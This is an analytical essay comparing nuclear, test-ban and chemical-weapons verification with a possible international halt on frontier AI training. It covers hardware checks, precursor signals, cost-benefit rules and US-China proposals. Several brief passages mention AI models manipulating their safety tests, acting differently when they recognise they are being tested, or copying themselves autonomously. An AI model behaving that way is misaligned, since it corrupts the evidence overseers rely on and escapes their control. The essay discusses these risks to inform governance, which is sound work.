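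*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that AI governance may not need a fixed end point. Developers with the most compute will stay ahead, and they can use their stronger models to build defences before weaker developers catch up. Governments would then only have to control the frontier as it moves, rather than defend one limit forever.

This could work for a licensing system if defences do improve as fast as attacks, but it is a poor basis for a long halt. If the leading developers stop, the frontier stops advancing, and anyone who continues in secret gets closer to it every month.

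### Governments and companies

The NPT's members are governments, but private companies decide when to train and release most leading models. Gibbons compares the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. A released model would do harm more slowly than a nuclear launch, through the people who misuse it. But in both cases one person can make a decision that endangers millions, and Gibbons thinks the analogy is helpful as a warning about that.

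It matters fairly little to inspectors whether a government or a company runs a facility. The IAEA already inspects many privately owned nuclear plants, and Baker counts this as a similarity between nuclear power and AI. Governments would sign the treaty and bind their companies by law. But a government can't credibly offer another country a halt unless it has the legal power to order one at home.

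In their podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. They are probably right about inspection powers and licences, which a country would need under any treaty. But a halt is harder to introduce at home before there is an international agreement, because companies and governments are afraid of stopping alone.

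### Who has to stop?

The NPT let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and asked all others not to acquire them. Under Article VI, all members also promise to negotiate towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline for disarmament and provides no inspections to verify it. A halt in frontier AI training would instead mainly restrict the leaders, because frontier training is by definition what they do. This is the most important difference between the two cases for a halt, because it changes who wants the agreement and who can enforce it.

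The nuclear powers had good reason to enforce the NPT, since each country that went without a bomb preserved their advantage. They could also offer peaceful nuclear technology in return, with little risk to their own security. An AI halt would restrain the countries best able to enforce it. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "pause button" for AI that borrows heavily from the nuclear system. They concede that this system has struggled to enforce its rules against "powerful actors" and give North Korea as the example. The United States and China would be far harder to coerce than North Korea.

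How much the leaders lose depends on the kind of halt. A *freeze* stops everyone where they are, so the leaders keep their lead. A *ceiling* lets everyone advance to the same level, so the leaders wait while the others catch up. Countries that are ahead will therefore prefer a freeze and those behind will prefer a ceiling, and each side has reason to suspect the other's proposal.

The compute limit in MIRI's draft would work more like a freeze than a ceiling, because it is lower than the compute used to train the leading models of 2025. A country without such a model could not legally train an equal one unless algorithms improved a lot, and the draft also restricts research on algorithms. This would recreate some of the inequality of the NPT, although countries that already have leading models would also have to stop improving them.

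Countries that are behind in AI have a precedent for their suspicion. According to Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), as reported by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 plan for international control because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In their account, the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what stability in AI would mean.

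The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) signed a series of treaties limiting their own weapons. These treaties, unlike the NPT, are precedents for binding the leaders. The two sides checked compliance by satellite and presumably with spies, and for some treaties with inspections too. Baker reports that neither side is widely thought to have attempted the worst possible violation, keeping far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed. Both sides had so many weapons that a few hidden ones would hardly have changed the balance. But a few months of hidden AI training might put the cheater ahead, so an AI agreement would need to catch smaller violations.

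A ban on nuclear tests is an even closer comparison, because it leaves existing bombs in place and stops an activity that helps states develop new ones, much as a training halt would leave existing models in use. An international network of about 300 stations listens for explosions and samples the air, and it detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Training a model produces no shock wave, so monitors of a training halt would lack that kind of evidence. The comprehensive test ban has also never entered into force, because some countries that must ratify it have not. Still, Baker found in 2023 that its signatories were generally thought to have complied.

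American export controls on chips resemble the NPT because they hold back countries that are behind. Ansari quotes Belfield, who calls the controls "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" and proposes a treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT. Keeping chips from other countries would not by itself stop the leading countries from training whatever they liked. Governments could combine the restrictions with a halt, so that the leaders stopped and nobody else could buy enough chips to overtake them. The leaders would then have a selfish reason to enforce at least the chip restrictions. The excluded countries would want something in return, and several of the proposals in Hatz's review offer them a share of AI's benefits.

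### Two kinds of nuclear verification

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that people who borrow from nuclear history for AI often confuse two kinds of verification. In one, IAEA inspectors check that a country's civil nuclear programme really is civil. In the other, used in arms control, governments that have agreed on limits check whether the other side is keeping to them. Arms control verification may require very intrusive visits or, as with the test ban, only remote sensors.

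A halt between the United States and China would be a promise between rivals, so arms control is the better model for the politics. The inspectors' daily work might still resemble the IAEA's, because they would visit commercial data centres that were still doing permitted work. The IAEA similarly monitors civil activity that is allowed to continue and looks for material diverted from it. MIRI's draft combines the two models by sending American and Chinese inspectors to civilian sites. This gives each country its own evidence, but neutral inspectors would more easily persuade everyone else.

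Panda and McKeon think politics has limited nuclear verification more than technology has, and they expect the same for AI. The IAEA's experience with Iran supports their view. Inspectors knew how to measure enriched uranium, but they couldn't do so once Iran kept them away from it.

### Can hardware make the checks manageable?

Baker makes the most careful case that AI verification is possible. Under one of Baker's sample rules, which is almost exactly a halt trigger, training of a large model should stop if its ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a set level on an objective test. Baker considers checking such rules with features built into chips, such as an activity log that nobody can alter without leaving evidence. For each likely objection, Baker looks for a nuclear agreement that overcame one at least as difficult.

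| Objection to inspections | Nuclear precedent | What AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors might learn secrets | American and Russian inspectors counted objects on missiles under soft covers that hid the design | Ways to check chips without exposing models or private data |
| They cost too much | States accept the cost of IAEA inspections, and Baker roughly estimates that direct inspection costs for AI would be similar or lower | Affordable monitoring features, and rules limited to large data centres |
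| Nobody has the legal authority | The IAEA began with research reactors and gained wider powers over decades | A limited first system that governments can expand quickly |

Baker's comparison is a useful answer to people who consider inspections of AI unthinkable, because governments have let rivals visit their nuclear missile bases, which once seemed unthinkable too. But Baker asks only whether each difficulty was overcome in at least one nuclear agreement, and an AI agreement might face all of them at once.

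The conclusion also depends on preparations that are far from complete. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms in 2026 and found that those a treaty needs most, such as chips that reliably count their own operations, are the least developed. Some experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board thought hardware checks between states were impossible, while the most optimistic thought they would take two years and tens of millions of dollars.

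Baker's own history shows the risk of starting with a weak system and leaving it alone. Negotiators in the 1970s designed IAEA safeguards around declared plants, partly because they expected intelligence services to find the secret ones. Iraq's programme proved them wrong. The Additional Protocol was meant to fix the problem, but each country had to agree to it separately. An AI treaty would have less time to fix such gaps.

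Sastry and colleagues use the nuclear comparison more narrowly. According to Hatz, they mainly borrow the idea of controlling an essential input, and they accept that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. This is the safest use of the analogy because control of an essential input is where AI most resembles nuclear technology. It can justify limits on who can train a large model, but it doesn't help judge how dangerous the model has become.

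### Are chemical weapons a better comparison?

The Chemical Weapons Convention also works by controlling precursors. It sorts chemicals into schedules by risk, and its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, visits plants that handle them. A member can request a challenge inspection of a suspect site. Ansari reports that Al Ramiah and colleagues see this control of precursors as a strong analogy for governing compute.

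The overlap between civil and dangerous uses of AI is more like that of chemicals than that of uranium. Many of the chemicals listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention have ordinary industrial uses, and its inspectors deal largely with private companies. The convention also bans chemical weapons for all its members, and those that had them agreed to destroy them, whereas the NPT recognises five members as nuclear powers. This makes the convention a much better model than the NPT for who has to stop in an AI halt.

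Schedules could suit AI as well. An agreement might require a report for one class of training run, require permission for the next and ban the highest, as MIRI's draft does with compute. Sorting models by what they can do would be harder, because a test may miss some of a model's abilities, whereas a chemist can identify a substance from a sample, whatever its owner says it is for.

Uranium remains the better comparison on supply, because there are far too many chemical plants for anyone to control them through a few manufacturers. A thief can also copy model weights, but not chemicals or uranium. The ability to make nerve agents is weak evidence of a weapons programme, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a halt based on early signs. Owning a large data centre is similarly weak evidence that a company or government intends to build something dangerous.

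## Is a precursor signal enough to justify a halt in AI training?

Weak evidence can be worth acting on if waiting for better evidence takes too long. After a signal appears, governments have to confirm it, agree on a response and make the developer comply. If the danger could arrive before they finish, a rule that requires proof could trigger a halt too late. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that a system which detects a banned training run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

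The slower governments are, the earlier the signal has to come. Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can do tasks of a certain length, and the length of task that models can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR recently measured. Governments that need t months to respond then have to set their trigger at

trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−t/3.6)

With a response time of four months, the trigger has to be at 46% of the dangerous level. The IAEA's board made its second finding against Iran in June 2025 and referred the country to the Security Council in September 2026, almost fifteen months later. Governments that slow would have to set the trigger at about one-eighteenth of the dangerous level. A model that far below the dangerous level may look harmless to everyone, including the people who have to order the halt.

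*Trust but Verify* (2026), from the AI governance research group GovAI, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in policies that don't work if they respond too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they delay. California's law tries to ease the dilemma by making AI companies disclose more evidence before legislators decide on anything stronger. This is sensible if danger builds up slowly, but gathering evidence also uses up the time available to respond.

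### False alarms and pretexts

Precursors have a poor record as proof of danger. About two-thirds of the countries that had an enrichment or reprocessing plant never acquired a bomb, and the aluminium tubes that helped justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq were probably for rockets. AI signals may well be less reliable, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to build huge data centres and train more capable models.

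A needless halt would leave expensive chips idle and delay useful products. It could also let someone who didn't stop, or only pretended to, take the lead.

Rivals might also use a vague signal as a pretext. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country. Some Americans suspect that China would use an agreement to hold back its rivals. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) opposes such agreements altogether. An analysis from NIPP, the think tank that published the essay, argues that China knows it is behind in several critical areas and would gain by slowing others while it tried to speed up.

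Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the US to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Thorbecke wants to keep safety talks separate from the economic contest so that existential risks don't become bargaining chips. A threat might get China to negotiate, but Thorbecke's approach seems better for a trigger that has to work for years. Each alarm would have to be credible to the country it hurts, and Chinese officials who had signed under a threat would have good reason to suspect further pressure.

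### When is a halt worth its cost?

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of a needless halt, and L the extra loss if governments fail to halt when the danger is real. If a halt would prevent that loss, halting pays when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

If L equals C, governments should halt only when the danger is more likely than not. If L is nine times C, a 10% chance is enough.

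To see what a signal adds, take an example with invented numbers. Suppose 5% of the training runs that evaluators check are dangerous. Their test flags 90% of the dangerous runs, but also 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 are dangerous and the test flags 45 of them. The other 950 are harmless and it flags 190. The chance that a flagged run is dangerous is therefore

45 / (45 + 190) = 19%

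If every flag led to a halt, there would be about 4.2 false halts for each true one. So halting on this signal is worthwhile only if L is more than 4.2 times C, because each true halt has to make up for the false ones.

The signal is still informative. It raises the chance that a run is dangerous from 5% to 19%, while a run that passes the test has about a 0.7% chance. Evaluators would improve the test more by reducing false alarms than by catching more dangerous runs. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5% would raise the chance of danger after a signal from 19% to 49%, whereas catching every dangerous run would raise it only to 21%.

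People disagree most about the 5%, which is the *base rate*, the share of runs that are dangerous before anyone tests them. The same test gives very different answers at other base rates:

| Base rate | Chance that a flagged run is dangerous | False halts per true halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 22 |
| 5% | 19% | 4.2 |
| 20% | 53% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 82% | 0.2 |

Two governments could accept the same test result and error rates and still disagree about whether to halt training. The IAEA avoids some of this disagreement by planning inspections without estimating whether a state wants a bomb, but anyone ordering a halt can't avoid it.

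If failing to halt could kill everyone, L is so large that C / (C + L) is close to zero, and almost any signal would justify a halt. By the same rule, governments should then halt without waiting for a signal, which is roughly MIRI's position. But a halt could also contribute to a catastrophe, for example if a less careful rival kept going and built the dangerous system first. If a needless halt had a 10% chance of causing the same loss, C would be at least a tenth of L, and governments would need at least a 9% chance of danger to justify halting.

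Panda and McKeon warn against designing verification around worst cases. They recognise why governments do it, since American planners never stopped worrying about a Soviet first strike. The cost rule gives a reason to resist, because under it a government must weigh the worst result of stopping as well as the worst result of continuing.

### Three months or five years

Whether a precursor signal justifies a halt depends heavily on how long the halt lasts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each month of a needless halt does 1 unit of harm and that failing to stop a real danger does 100.

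| Length of halt | Cost if needless | Chance of danger needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 3 | 2.9% |
| Five years | 60 | 37.5% |

A 19% signal therefore justifies the three-month halt but not the five-year one. An open-ended halt is even harder to justify, because nobody can put a limit on C. Each additional month may also do more harm than the last, as rivals catch up and researchers leave for countries that haven't stopped training.

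A short halt prevents nothing if training resumes unchanged. By the same cost rule, at a 19% chance of danger, the three-month halt is justified only if it has at least about a 13% chance of preventing the loss when the danger is real. That chance depends on what people do during the three months.

They could run another test. If it had the same error rates as the original and its mistakes were independent of the original's, another positive result would raise the chance of danger from 19% to 52%, enough to justify the five-year halt. A negative result would lower it to about 3%, and training could probably resume. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because a model that recognises when people are testing it might fool both tests in the same way.

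Even short halts would be disruptive if they were common. With the error rates in the example, almost one check in four would lead to a halt, and most of those halts would be needless. Governments, like the operators of nuclear plants, might start to ignore the alarms.

### Three standards of proof

An agreement also has to specify what somebody must show before a halt begins.

| Grounds for a halt | What has to be shown | Who bears the burden |
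|---|---|---|
| The developer crossed a threshold | A measurement above the agreed number | Inspectors, who have to defend the measurement |
| Inspectors can't verify compliance | Gaps in the evidence that inspectors need | The developer or its government, which has to fill the gaps |
| The model is dangerous | A serious harm that it would probably cause | Whoever wants the halt |

A crossed threshold is the quickest signal to establish, because nobody has to discuss intentions or predict harm, but it is also the weakest evidence of danger. A developer could exceed a compute limit by 1%, as Iran did with its uranium limit in July 2019, without making the world noticeably less safe.

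Requiring a halt when a developer's compliance cannot be verified resembles the standard in IAEA safeguards agreements. It stops a developer from escaping a halt by keeping inspectors out, but almost every AI company would fail this standard today. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), governments could verify rules for AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need monitoring hardware in the data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides trust to run checks without exposing private information. Until something like this exists, a failure to verify compliance would mainly reflect the lack of equipment.

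Proof of danger would justify the longest halt, but it may be impossible to get in time. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even developers have trouble verifying many properties of their own models, and that methods for studying a model's inner workings can't yet reliably demonstrate anything about the model to outsiders.

Some proposals therefore reverse the burden of proof. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes that developers demonstrate to their national authorities that a system won't cross red lines, such as copying itself autonomously or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. This has the opposite problem. If neither side can prove its case, training continues when regulators must prove danger but stops, perhaps for good, when developers must prove safety. The proposal also includes early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may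 be close to a red line. Authorities could demand stronger evidence of safety only above those levels, which would not affect most developers.

The cost rule suggests using different standards for halts of different lengths. A crossed threshold could justify a halt of a few weeks while inspectors examine the project. If the developer refused them access, the halt could continue until it let them in, so a developer that wanted to resume quickly would have a reason to cooperate. An open-ended halt would require substantial evidence of danger.

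### Can rivals agree on warning signs?

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that governments negotiate when to slow or pause AI development instead of how fast it should move. Wagman, who formerly led Israel's authority against money laundering, thinks Washington and Beijing only have to agree that neither benefits from losing control of AI, or from AI that enables catastrophic biological or cyber attacks, even if they disagree about surveillance, censorship or military AI. They would settle in advance on warning signs that capabilities are approaching a danger faster than safeguards can keep up, and specified development steps would slow or pause when those signs appeared.

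The possible signs Wagman lists include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual increases in computing. Wagman also includes development methods that make it harder for people to see what autonomous systems are doing.

An increase in computing power is probably the easiest of these signs to measure from outside, but it would cause many false alarms because AI companies keep adding chips. A model's attempts to manipulate tests would be more worrying and harder for outsiders to detect, and if they succeeded, they would also corrupt the evidence for other signs. There is no common unit for comparing capabilities with safeguards, so the two governments could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether to halt training.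 The proposal needs numerical thresholds before it becomes a trigger in the strict sense.

Requiring two signs at once would reduce false alarms but miss more dangerous runs. If each sign had the error rates from the earlier example and the two were independent, a rule requiring both would flag 4% of harmless runs instead of 20%, and miss 19% of dangerous runs instead of 10%. *Ahead of Beijing*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes applying intelligence agencies' crisis-warning methods to early signs that people are losing control of AI. These methods might help choose the signs, though analysts have no past losses of control on that scale to test them against.

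Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, calls nuclear arms control the wrong analogy because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure. Wagman would instead model enforcement on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Expert panels would judge companies and states, which would gain trust and market access by complying and face rising costs if they didn't. Wagman says more than 120 countries have adopted the task force's cryptocurrency rules, so the approach can spread without a slow treaty.

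Losing market access is a serious threat to most countries, but a much weaker one to the United States and China, whose markets everyone else needs. Wagman recognises that the two would need an understanding with each other, with a wider coalition such as the G20 adding pressure.

Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, considers a more modest agreement. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors observe them. This would give both sides warning without halting AI development. He thinks the agreement is plausible only if neither country expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, because a government that expected this would gain too much from surprise.

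His warnings apply equally to a halt. One is that inspectors can't easily separate evidence of compliance from secrets, because the same cluster may serve commercial, intelligence and military projects. Another is that better analysis helps spies as well as inspectors. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, and a rival could store them and analyse them later with better AI.

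Daley also warns that governments decide how much verification is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year for a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and their measurements couldn't determine how much doubt governments should accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Opponents of a complete ban also emphasised that a country could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but opponents could choose the assumptions that made it look easiest.

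These problems reinforce one another. Fear of spying makes a government restrict access, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. The rival then demands more access, and the fear of spying grows. Daley suggests limiting what monitors can collect and letting the inspected country check what they keep. He also wants trusted experts to test possible ways of cheating and publish the uncertainties, so that politicians can't invent a new technical objection whenever agreement is close. He doesn't expect this to remove the problem.

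Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic in their two-part article. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in Just Security, they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they maintain that governments can constrain how companies develop and release frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

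Regulating the process has an advantage over judging the finished model, because an auditor can check whether a company followed a required step without predicting what the model will do. But a company could follow every step and still build something dangerous. Whether restraint is rational also depends on the odds of getting caught, as in Gan's model of a pause.

False accusations could also end a pause that both sides were honouring. Suppose inspectors check a country every three months for three years, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false accusation is then 46%, so a workable agreement needs a way to survive one.

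### Designs suggested by the nuclear record

*Graded steps* let governments respond to a weak signal without immediately imposing a full halt. Daley suggests enhanced inspections, or suspending access to each other's markets. But an offender can adapt to the steps, as Iran did by spacing out its breaches so that none seemed worth a crisis. Steps also take time. At the recent pace, the length of task that models can do would more than double over four one-month steps.

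With a *provisional halt*, training stops on limited evidence while a panel reviews the case by a fixed deadline, which limits the harm from a false alarm. But the panel may not agree in time. A developer can then benefit from delaying the review if the halt ends automatically, while a rival can prolong the halt indefinitely by blocking agreement if it continues automatically. The drafters could end the halt by default but pause the countdown whenever the developer withholds access, though the parties would then argue about what counts as withholding.

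If governments fix the consequences in advance, they don't need a new agreement during a crisis, as with the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran. But a false alarm would trigger an automatic halt too. Developers could also stay below a fixed line while advancing in other ways, as Iran did when it kept its 20% enriched uranium under Netanyahu's limit but added centrifuges.

Revising a threshold on a schedule keeps it from going out of date. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty. According to *New AI Safety Treaty Paper Out*, which summarises the proposal, national AI safety institutes would set and revise a compute threshold, and models above it would need audits. But each revision reopens negotiations, and a country whose next model would cross the new threshold has a reason to object. An automatic formula would avoid renegotiation but could assume the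 wrong rate of algorithmic progress. To offset two years of progress, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^23 if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, or 2.8 × 10^22 if it improves sixfold.

A separate technical body could measure and report while governments decided what to do, much as the IAEA's staff and board divide the work. Its findings would be more credible than a rival's accusations, but it couldn't make anyone act on them. It would also need capable partners in each country. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating AI models. A June 2026 executive order began to create a classified process focused on cyber risks, but that process is voluntary and incomplete. Many Chinese agencies have a stake in the subject, but none has clear authority to evaluate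 frontier AI risks.

Scientists could start some of the work before governments decide who is in charge. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, think verification could let the two countries cooperate more on risks that cross borders. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. AI moves too fast for that schedule, so he proposes short rounds of joint or parallel tests, unofficial at first if necessary, to find out what monitors can detect, how quickly, and which secrets they expose.
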